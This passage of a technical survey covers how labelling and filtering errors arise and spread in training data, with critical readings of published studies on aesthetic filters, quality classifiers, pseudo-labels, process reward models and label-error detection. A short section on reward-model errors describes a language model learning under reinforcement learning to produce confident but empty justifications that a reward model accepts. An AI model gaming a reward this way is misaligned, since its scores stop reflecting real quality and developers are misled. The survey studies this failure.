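An aesthetic filter depends even more on who supplied the ratings. Taylor and colleagues traced those behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| SAC | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
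| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in SAC, which consists of AI-generated images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, included each dataset once in the training data because he liked those results best. One volunteer's rating of an image therefore seems to have counted as much as the average of about 200 votes on another. Members of the contest site also judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, while the other raters judged images without a theme.

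Researchers often fine-tune image generators on images that score at least 6.5. In the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, 25 websites supplied 52% of these images, and independent artists and photographers show or sell their work on several of those sites. Images passed the 6.5 threshold more often than chance would predict if their captions mentioned women, and less often if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

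Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached the threshold of 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. In a collection of mostly modern paintings, the threshold was reached by 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, a painter of Paris street scenes. Only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí reached it.

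The museum results reflect the kinds of object each department holds as well as cultural bias. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or higher, so the predictor's higher scores for flat, realistic pictures must explain part of the pattern. Whatever the cause, a filter based on these scores removes most images from traditions that favour objects or abstraction.

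The cause of a bias matters to anyone who wants to correct it, and *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how easily a test can misidentify it. Xu lightened and darkened only the skin in images of faces. On AI-generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, it appeared to favour lighter skin, but less than a sixth as strongly. The main effect in the photographs was that both lightening and darkening the skin lowered the score, by about as much as changing the lightness of the background did. The predictor thus seems to penalise altered photographs, which fits the audit's description of it as a measure of photorealism. The experiment did not test the differences between captions, because Xu changed only pixels.

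### Why filtering improves benchmark results anyway

Despite these biases, models trained on filtered data usually do better on benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, argues against the common explanation that the filter finds web pages that resemble high-quality text.

Researchers studied filters that need no ratings, like the one used for the DCLM dataset. A classifier learns to tell documents in a small high-quality set from ordinary web documents, and the filter keeps the web documents that score as most likely to belong to the high-quality set. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on the documents that were kept. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose as the filter became stricter, but when the high-quality set consisted of mathematical pages, it fell again at the strictest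 settings.

If the kept data resembled the high-quality set, these models should also have become better at predicting text from that set. For every high-quality set except ARC-Easy itself, the models improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, a model trained on strictly filtered data was worse at predicting high-quality text than one trained on the unfiltered web.

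The reason lies in what the classifier learns. Let $p_{\text{HQ}}(x)$ be the probability of a document in the high-quality set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability on the web. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

which rises with the likelihood ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{HQ}}(x)/p_{\text{web}}(x)$. The filter therefore ranks documents by how much more common they are in the high-quality set than on the web. Suppose explanatory articles make up 30% of the high-quality set and 10% of the web, while worked science problems make up 2% and 0.1%. The ratios are 3 and 20. A strict filter keeps the science problems and rejects the articles, although articles are fifteen times as common in the high-quality set.

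In effect, the method also filters the high-quality set. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one such set into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, the models' predictions steadily improved on the top tenth and became much worse on the bottom tenth. The bottom tenth looks most like ordinary web text, which contains some noise, so neglecting it does little harm to benchmark results. Neglecting it may also give some protection against errors in the high-quality set, because a poor document included by mistake will often look like an ordinary web page.

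The team found that filtered data can be better for training than the high-quality data itself. They used a filter to select the top 20% of the web, treated this selection as a new high-quality set, and filtered the web again to find the 1% that scored highest against it. A model trained on the 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. This shows that stricter filtering helped. It is weaker evidence that filtered data is better for training than text that people have carefully selected, because the "high-quality" set here was itself the output of a fairly loose filter.

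Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict even the dirtier data better, because clean examples are easier to learn from. Datasets with different shares of scrambled documents mostly passed this test, but datasets ranked by the filter's scores did not. They conclude that the filter mainly brings the training data closer to what benchmarks test, and recommend using it to remove bad documents at scale instead of searching for a tiny set of excellent ones.

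The argument does not apply directly to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts ratings and has no high-quality set to compare with the web. But its developers also judged their filter by benchmarks, so a similar caution applies to their results. Testing how the data affects a model is a more direct check. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on a language model for phones and similar devices, describes adding candidate data in the last steps of training an almost finished model and measuring how much the model improves. This takes much less compute than training a new model for each candidate, and the MiniCPM4 developers used it to choose examples for training their quality classifier. The result still depends on how they measure improvement.

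### Filters for other languages

Most quality classifiers were built for English, and developers would like to reuse them for other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, then scored the translations with English classifiers. They trained a small network to predict these scores from the original texts. Biases in the English classifiers and quirks of the translations can therefore enter the labels for all 100 languages.

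Models with one billion parameters nonetheless did well on benchmarks when trained on documents chosen by the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier. They averaged 41.4%, compared with 38.5% without a quality classifier and 41.2% with the best existing multilingual filter. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, models with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6% with the adapted classifier, 61.4% with the existing filter, and 59.3% with a version of the classifier trained only on English text. Results for individual countries rose or fell by several points, so these differences are uncertain.

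The classifier gave lower scores to text in languages missing from its training data, but it still ranked encyclopaedia-like text above ordinary web pages in those languages. A single threshold for all languages would therefore reject too many pages in the languages it wasn't trained on. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided this by keeping the top 10% of documents within each language.

A classifier can even work in a language quite different from those it was trained on. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French text. The model trained on that text averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% when the classifier was trained on French. That difference is smaller than the 0.8 points by which French results varied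 with the random seed, so the two classifiers were about equally good.

This could mean that good writing has features in common across languages, or that the classifier learned to recognise formatting. Turki and colleagues cannot rule out the second explanation, because the examples of high-quality text included Wikipedia extracts and question-and-answer templates, which look similar in every language. They got better results in French and Spanish when they trained the classifier to distinguish high-quality text from fluent but uninformative pages instead of random pages. This change makes formatting and fluency less useful as clues.

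They also found that keeping the usual 10% of documents can be too strict. Keeping 15% raised the average from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish. In Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% of documents worked better than selecting 10% or 20% and repeating them many times.

### Gender bias in translation filters

Developers of translation systems remove bad sentence pairs from their training data using quality estimators, which are models that score a translation without comparing it to a human reference. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimators on translations from English into languages that mark gender. When the English sentence left a person's gender open, most estimators scored a masculine translation higher than an otherwise identical feminine one. The feminine translations were equally valid but fell below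 quality thresholds more often.

The differences in score were often small, but a strict threshold magnifies their effect. Suppose scores are normally distributed and feminine translations score on average a tenth of a standard deviation lower than masculine ones. If half of the masculine translations pass the threshold, feminine ones pass 8% less often. They pass 16% less often if only a tenth of the masculine translations pass, and 24% less often if only one in a hundred does.

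One scorer, CometKiwi 22, became more biased as its overall accuracy improved. Some test items came with a preceding sentence that made the person's gender clear. Translating this sentence too, instead of leaving it in English, reduced the scorer's total error rate from 28% to 19%. Nearly all of the improvement was on sentences about men, so the error rate for women went from 0.84 times the rate for men to 6.68 times. A developer who looked only at total errors would have chosen the more biased version. Researchers have since proposed ways to reduce the bias, including *FairQE* (2026), which uses several models working together.

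### Filters that remove dangerous knowledge

A safety filter aims to remove one kind of document, so missing one is usually worse than removing a harmless document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Their first filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from relevant scientific papers. The filter either removes a document that contains at least two of the terms or sends it to a small classifier for a second check.

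The team deliberately removed too much. The list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Adding the classifier as a second stage, with a cut-off of 50%, would have reduced this to 0.9%. But for the version they tested most, they set the cut-off at about 1%, so even slight suspicion was enough to exclude a document.

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list caught 98.0% of the relevant documents, and 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. When the team added web documents labelled by Llama, these figures became 98.2% and 44%. The 98.2% is little evidence of how many relevant documents the list catches on the web, because the team drew the added documents from those the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Counting all 1,027 relevant web documents as caught raises the rate from 98.0% to exactly 98.2%, which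 confirms this. Nobody knows how many relevant pages without the listed terms remained in the training data. Estimating that number would require labelling a sample of the documents the list did not flag.

Tests of the trained models give indirect evidence. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Filter | Multiple-choice questions | Same topics, options not shown | Average on general benchmarks |
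|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the options together, but they still scored about ten points above chance on multiple-choice questions. They may have learned enough to do this from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary biology, or they may have used clues in the options. Clues are a less likely explanation, though still possible, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

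The second stage let more documents through but barely reduced safety on these tests. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a filter cannot be the only safeguard. Training methods that tolerate some mislabelled dangerous text may help with the documents the filter misses.

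## Do errors grow when labels are reused further down a chain?

Labels can pass through several models. One team trains a classifier on model-generated labels and uses it to label a new dataset, and another team trains the next classifier on that dataset. Whether errors build up depends on how many correct labels each stage spoils and how many wrong ones it repairs. If a stage spoils a share $a$ of the correct labels and repairs a share $c$ of the wrong ones, the share of wrong labels changes from $e_t$ to

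$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + a\,(1-e_t).$$

Suppose each of four stages spoils 5% of the correct labels and repairs nothing. Then $0.95^4$, or 81.5%, of the labels are still correct at the end and 18.5% are wrong. If there are only two classes and each stage flips a random 5% of the labels, a later flip sometimes restores the correct label. In that case $c$ is also 5%, and $(1-0.9^4)/2$, or 17.2%, end up wrong. The two cases differ little after four stages but a great deal after twenty:

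| Wrong labels each stage repairs | Wrong after 4 stages | Wrong after 20 stages | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 64.2% | 100% |
| 5% (independent flips) | 17.2% | 43.9% | 50% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The error rate eventually levels off at $a/(a+c)$, so even modest repair stops the growth. A student that outperforms its labeller is one source of repair.

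Correlated errors can grow more slowly than this. If all four stages use similar models and mislabel the same 5% of examples, the total error rate stays at 5%. But those errors are harder to notice, because the labels from the first and fourth stages never disagree. With independent flips, they disagree on about 14% of examples, so anyone who compares them can see that some labels are wrong.

### Benchmarks derived from ImageNet

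ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers. Many later benchmarks reuse its images and labels, or collect new images for the same classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 images in ImageNet-1k's validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

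The team also estimated how many labels are wrong in six derived benchmarks, without relabelling them. It chose two models with uncorrelated errors, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the images on which both predicted the same class. It then measured how often this shared prediction differed from the corrected labels on ImageNet and from the existing labels on each derived benchmark, and attributed the excess over the ImageNet rate to labelling errors.

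| Benchmark | Conflicts with corrected ImageNet labels | Conflicts with the benchmark's labels | Ratio | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 2.4 | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 5.8 | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.97% | 4.99% | 1.7 | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2.8 | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 1.7 | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 1.95% | 4.76% | 2.4 | 293 |

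The ImageNet figures vary because each comparison uses only the classes that appear in the benchmark. For ImageNet-V2, the excess is 6.41 percentage points, which across 6,801 images gives the estimate of 436 wrong labels.

Volkov and colleagues conclude from the ratios of 1.7 to 5.8 that derived benchmarks inherit and amplify ImageNet's errors. The ratios are weak evidence of amplification because the ImageNet column measures the models against the corrected labels. To show that errors grew, the researchers would have to compare the benchmarks with the original labels, about 12% of which were wrong.

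All six benchmarks also use newly collected images, so they can't have copied individual wrong labels from ImageNet, but they can inherit its faulty class definitions. For example, the ImageNet class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A team that collects new pictures for such a class has to guess what belongs in it.

The estimates assume that the two models behave the same way on ImageNet and on the benchmarks. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators selected images that classifiers get wrong, and for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. The corrected ImageNet labels also accept any of several objects in a picture. If a benchmark label names only one of them, a correct prediction of another counts as a conflict. However, the method misses wrong labels on images where the models disagree. The team describes its counts as lower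 bounds, which is correct only if the assumption about the models holds.

### Copied labels in protein databases

Biologists have worked for decades with labels copied from one database entry to another. A protein database stores each protein's sequence with a label for its function, but laboratories have tested only a small fraction of the proteins. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme labels in the UniProt database were based on experiments. Software had inferred the rest, often by copying the label of a similar sequence. When the copied label is itself a prediction, biologists call this *transitive annotation*.

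Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (*Annotation Error in Public Databases*, 2009) checked 7,255 labelled sequences from 37 enzyme families that were well studied in laboratories. In three databases that relied mainly on software, the average share of wrong labels ranged from about 5% to 63% across six groups of related families. In Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, it was close to zero for most families. About 85% of the errors in the database they studied most closely were labels more specific than the evidence supported. Typically, a sequence that clearly belonged to a group of related enzymes was labelled as one particular member.

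For five of the six groups, the three automated databases had nearly identical error rates (24%, 22% and 22% in one group, for example). Many of their entries were the same sequences with the same labels, so a biologist who compared two of the databases would often have found the same mistake in both.

The share of wrong labels among new submissions also rose, from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues found that early mislabelled proteins later acquired similar neighbours with the same wrong label. For example, one protein labelled "mandelate racemase" probably performs a different reaction, and 11 very similar sequences have the same label. This pattern suggests copying but does not prove it, because the databases did not record where each label came from. The 37 families were also harder to label than most, since similar enzymes in them perform different reactions.

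When the team rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences, 96% still had the same label, and only three had been corrected. One reason is that an archive preserves what the submitting scientists wrote, so its managers usually cannot change a label themselves.

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) ran laboratory tests on 65 proteins listed under a single enzyme class in the BRENDA database. Of these, 41 lacked the stretch of sequence typical of the class. From these tests and from sequence comparisons, they concluded that proteins without this stretch probably do not belong in the class. Such proteins made up 78% of the class in 2017 and 87% in 2019. The mislabeling probably began with old mistakes, in which researchers took two bacterial enzymes of other kinds for members of this class or a closely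 related one.

The class grew from 1,058 sequences to 1,659 in that time. (The paper gives the starting size as 601 in one place, but 601 is the increase.) The number of sequences with the typical stretch fell by 11, so proteins that probably did not belong accounted for all the growth. Unlike in the simple formula, the rate of new errors was not constant here. The more wrong entries a class contains, the more new sequences will resemble one of them and receive the same label.

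Machine learning has not removed the problem. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues checked the labels that a neural network had given to 453 little-studied proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. They judged 166 labels correct, 42 uncertain and 245 (54%) inconsistent with the evidence. Of the inconsistent labels, 126 were ones the network had given to several proteins. For instance, it labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembles that family. The researchers suggest that the network falls back on labels that are common in its training data when it can't tell functions apart. If such labels entered the next training set, they would make the common classes even more common.

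These figures come from difficult families and little-studied proteins, so they are not the error rate of protein databases as a whole. Pop and colleagues think the harm to biology has probably been limited, because errors may cancel out, correct data may outweigh them, and follow-up experiments catch some. They add that few researchers have measured how errors spread, and that the experiments are expensive.

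One remedy is to shorten the chain. *A Manual Curation Strategy to Improve Genome Annotation* recommends copying labels only from proteins that laboratories have tested. A single step can still introduce an error, but the error can't pass from one prediction to the next. UniProt's main rule system similarly transfers experimentally verified labels to unstudied proteins. But automation also increases the number of labels that depend on each decision. *UniProt*, the database's progress report, reports that an update to another of the database's systems created 9,141 rules and about 120 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule.

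### Models that learn from their own predictions

In self-training, a model learns from labels it predicted itself, so its mistakes can become its training targets. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines *confirmation bias* as overfitting to a network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network becomes more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct.

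Suppose a classifier trains on a few hundred labelled photographs and then predicts the classes of many unlabelled ones. It gives a photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, so the photograph gets the pseudo-label "cat". The usual training loss changes each class's score in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. The gap for "cat" is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so training raises the cat score for this photograph and similar ones. In the next round the classifier might predict "cat" with 75% probability, although it has no new information about the animal.

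A soft label of exactly 60% and 40% would match the prediction, so training on it would have no effect. The loop strengthens a mistake only if something makes the labels more certain than the predictions. Hard labels do this. So does the extra term that Arazo and colleagues added to encourage confident predictions, because their soft labels gave too little guidance without it.

Arazo and colleagues measured the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 true labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Adding mixup, which makes networks less confident by training them on blends of two images and their labels, reduced this to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, the error rate was 32.1% even with mixup. A batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so the pseudo-labels dominated training. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number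 of true labels for every batch.

Another common safeguard is to accept a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, according to *MTSSL* (2026). In the example, the threshold would exclude the photograph of the dog in the first round. This prevents the model from training on its early guesses, but leaves fewer pseudo-labels to learn from.

A threshold does not exclude confident mistakes. If a model's confidence is accurate, at most 5% of the labels it accepts at 0.95 are wrong, but an overconfident model might get 20% of them wrong. *CoVar* (2026) points out that training then reinforces these errors. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that threshold methods became more overconfident and accepted many more false labels as the number of true labels fell, which is when self-training is most useful. A mistake rejected at 60% confidence can also be accepted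 later if training on similar photographs raises the model's confidence in it to 96%.

Self-training can also stop helping without making the model worse. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) describes how confirmation bias often halts improvement after a few rounds.

### Majority votes as rewards

Language models can learn from their own answers in a similar way. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the responses that match it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can reinforce a wrong answer. If the wrong answer is the most common, training rewards it and the model gives it more often. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round doubles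 the odds of the rewarded answer. The wrong answer's share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Judged by its own pseudo-labels, the model appears increasingly reliable, while its accuracy falls from 40% to 8%.

Taking more samples does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority vote into two parts. The first is the chance that a small sample misses the model's most common answer, and it shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The second is the bias that remains when that answer is wrong. If each try has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only about 2%.

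Training a model on its own labels often improves it but sometimes makes it collapse later. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes the collapse to rewards that favour consistency over correctness. When the researchers generated all the labels in advance with a fixed earlier version of the model, training was much more stable and performance was about as good. The fixed labels still contained errors, but the model could no longer change them as it trained.

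*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why wrong votes often do little damage. Each training step combines the updates from many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Updates from wrong votes on unrelated questions largely cancel out because they push the model in unrelated directions, while updates from correct votes share a direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, yet the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

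A test with artificial errors supports this explanation. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the average direction of the update did not change. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction. However, the cancellation applies only to individual training steps, and a model trained on true answers still performed better in the end in their experiments.

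Training on mostly wrong labels can still improve a model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 questions, chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Training amplified errors on those questions but improved results on two separate sets of competition problems. With so few questions, the model may have overfitted to them without changing how it answers others, so the result is weak evidence about large training sets.

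### Automatic labels for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Training one requires step labels, which are expensive to collect from people. Math-Shepherd, an early method, made them automatically by having a language model continue the solution several times from a given step. The step's label depends on how often these continuations reach the known final answer.

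Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried this at Alibaba with eight continuations per step. They counted a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. But this measures the chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct, because a model may recover from a wrong step or fail to finish after a correct one.

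Suppose each of eight continuations from a step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The method labels the step correct if at least one succeeds, which has a probability of $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If the step is wrong but the model sometimes recovers by luck, the method mislabels it 57% of the time. If the step is correct but the problem is hard, the method mislabels it 43% of the time. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, although a step should not become correct because a stronger model continues from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this fault.

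Zhang and colleagues compared, on two tests, reward models trained on labels from different sources. One test measured how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution. The other, best-of-8, used each model to choose among eight solutions and checked only the final answer of the chosen one.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1 for finding errors | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
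| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, the team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results at finding errors, with the fewest examples, but almost the worst results in best-of-8. Someone who ran only best-of-8 would have chosen the research team's own continuation labels. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of these reward models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The test is also inherently flawed because it gives full credit for a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Most reward models rarely detect the errors in such solutions. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

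To fix this, the team kept an example only if the labels from the continuations and from a language model acting as judge put the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5. The judge scored 61.2 when tested directly, so errors do not have to grow along the chain. The filter probably helps because the two labeling methods make different mistakes.

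### Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A reward model that makes few errors on ordinary answers can make many on the answers that developers select with it. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a language model produces 100 answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

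With 1,000 wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.99%. A developer who keeps searching until an answer passes will therefore nearly always find one, even if no correct answer exists. The effect is weaker on easy problems, where most of the answers that pass are correct.

If the errors are correlated, fewer problems have a wrongly accepted answer. In the extreme case, the reward model accepts either all 100 wrong answers to a problem or none, and the chance that it accepts any falls from 63% to 1%. But reinforcement learning makes correlated errors more dangerous, because the language model can learn to produce whatever the accepted answers have in common. Suppose 1% of its answers contain a confident but empty justification, which the reward model always accepts. If each round of training doubles the odds of such a justification, 56% of answers contain one after seven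 rounds. The reward model's original error rate then no longer applies to the answers it scores, even though the reward model itself has not changed.

Learned reward models can make the error of favouring the same kind of response on every question. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, rewards with this error, including those from a learned reward model, gave updates that matched the true rewards less closely than majority votes did.

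## Can wrong labels be found without checking them all?

Most automatic methods for finding wrong labels train a classifier on the labels and look for examples where its prediction disagrees with the label. If a thousand lecture transcripts are labelled "good" and a very similar one is labelled "bad", the "bad" label is probably a mistake. This works well for isolated mistakes but much less well for a labelling model's systematic errors, because the classifier can learn those errors and then agree with the wrong labels.

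### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known of these methods. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes its steps. Suppose a labeller has marked 300 web pages as good and 700 as bad.

The method needs class probabilities for each page from a classifier that did not train on that page, since a classifier can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. Developers usually get these out-of-sample probabilities by cross-validation. They split the pages into, say, five parts, train five classifiers on four parts each, leaving out a different part each time, and use each classifier to score the part it did not train on.

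Next comes a threshold for each class. It is the average probability of that class among the pages that carry its label:

$$t_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i = k} \hat p_k(x_i),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of pages labelled $k$ and $\hat p_k(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability that page $i$ belongs to class $k$. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for "good" and 0.85 for "bad". A page is then confidently good if its probability of being good exceeds 0.70, and confidently bad if its probability of being bad exceeds 0.85. Having a separate threshold for each class allows for a classifier that is generally less sure about one of them. If a page passes several thresholds, its most probable class counts.

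The method compares these confident predictions with the labels:

| | Confidently good | Confidently bad | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled good | 160 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| Labelled bad | 25 | 475 | 200 | 700 |

The classifier is confident about 200 of the 300 pages labelled good, and it classifies 40 of those 200 (20%) as bad. Applying that share to all 300 pages suggests that 60 are wrongly labelled. Of the 700 pages labelled bad, the classifier is confident about 500 and classifies 25 of those (5%) as good, which suggests another 35 wrong labels. The estimated noise rate is therefore 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%.

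The last step is to rank the labels suspected of being wrong. One version lists the 60 pages labelled good that have the lowest probability of being good, and the 35 pages labelled bad that have the lowest probability of being bad. Another version sets a quota for each pair of classes, which matters when there are more than two classes.

### Scores gathered during training

Other methods avoid cross-validation by recording how a single classifier's predictions change as it trains. Networks often learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong label tends to conflict with the predictions for longer than a right one. The *area under the margin* (AUM) measures this conflict. It uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. If $z_k^{(t)}$ is the logit of class $k$ in epoch $t$ (one pass over the training data), an example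 with the label $\tilde y$ scores

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_{\tilde y}^{(t)} - \max_{k \neq \tilde y} z_k^{(t)}\Big).$$

Suppose a correctly labelled page has margins of 1, 3, 4 and 4 over four epochs, and a wrongly labelled page has margins of −3, −2, 1 and 4. After the last epoch both pages have a margin of 4, but their average margins are 3 and 0.

A related method, dataset cartography, averages the probability of the given label over the epochs. Pickler and colleagues combined the two ideas. They average each class's probability over all epochs to get $\bar p_k$, and then compare the given label with its strongest competitor:

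$$s = \log\frac{\max_{k\neq\tilde y}\bar p_k}{\bar p_{\tilde y}}.$$

A positive score means that the network preferred another class on average.

### Which method finds the most errors?

Pickler and colleagues compared these methods and many variants in 17 settings, using images and tables of measurements. Each method had to flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, so every wrong label it missed meant a correct label flagged by mistake. The team measured the share of wrong labels that each method missed. The confident-learning figures here are for the version with a quota for each class.

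| Data and errors | Noise rate | Margin on averaged probabilities | AUM | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial, spread over all classes | 20% | 7.2% missed | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, artificial, always to one other class | 20% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 9% | 23.4% | 23.9% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, more human errors | 40% | 12.6% | 13.1% | 16.5% |
| Clothing photographs, real errors | 38% | 28.4% | 29.1% | 38.4% |
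| Food photographs, real errors | 19% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

The margin on averaged probabilities was the most reliable method, but not always the best. On the food photographs, averaging the probability of the given label alone missed slightly fewer errors (33.1%). Versions of a clustering method did best on four of the seven tabular datasets, and on one of these the best version missed 21% of the errors, compared with 31% for the margin. Cross-validation usually made the margin-based methods worse. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each classifier learns from less data and because probabilities from different classifiers may not be comparable.

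In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) combined eight detectors, using a model trained to predict from a dataset's properties how much weight each detector should get. On average, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone.

The benchmark also makes detection easier than it is in practice, because it gives the detectors the true noise rate, which developers rarely know. It includes no text data. In one class of clothing photographs, 1,185 of 1,334 labels were wrong, and most detectors did no better than picking labels at random.

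Confident learning can be too cautious when it chooses how many labels to flag. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) found that it kept false alarms low on medical images but missed many errors. Their alternative uses a network's inner features instead of its final predictions. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and flags an example that would be much more likely under the other label. They report that this finds markedly more errors without losing precision.

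### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

Sometimes an auditor receives a finished model and its training data, but no records from training. If the model has memorised the wrong labels, its predictions no longer reveal them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a *label-swap audit* for this case in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

The audit uses gradients. An example's gradient lists how strongly each weight in the network would need to change to fit the label better. Once the network has memorised a label, the gradient becomes small, but its distribution over the weights still carries information. For an example with gradient $g$, the audit therefore computes

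$$q = \frac{|g|}{\|g\|_1},$$

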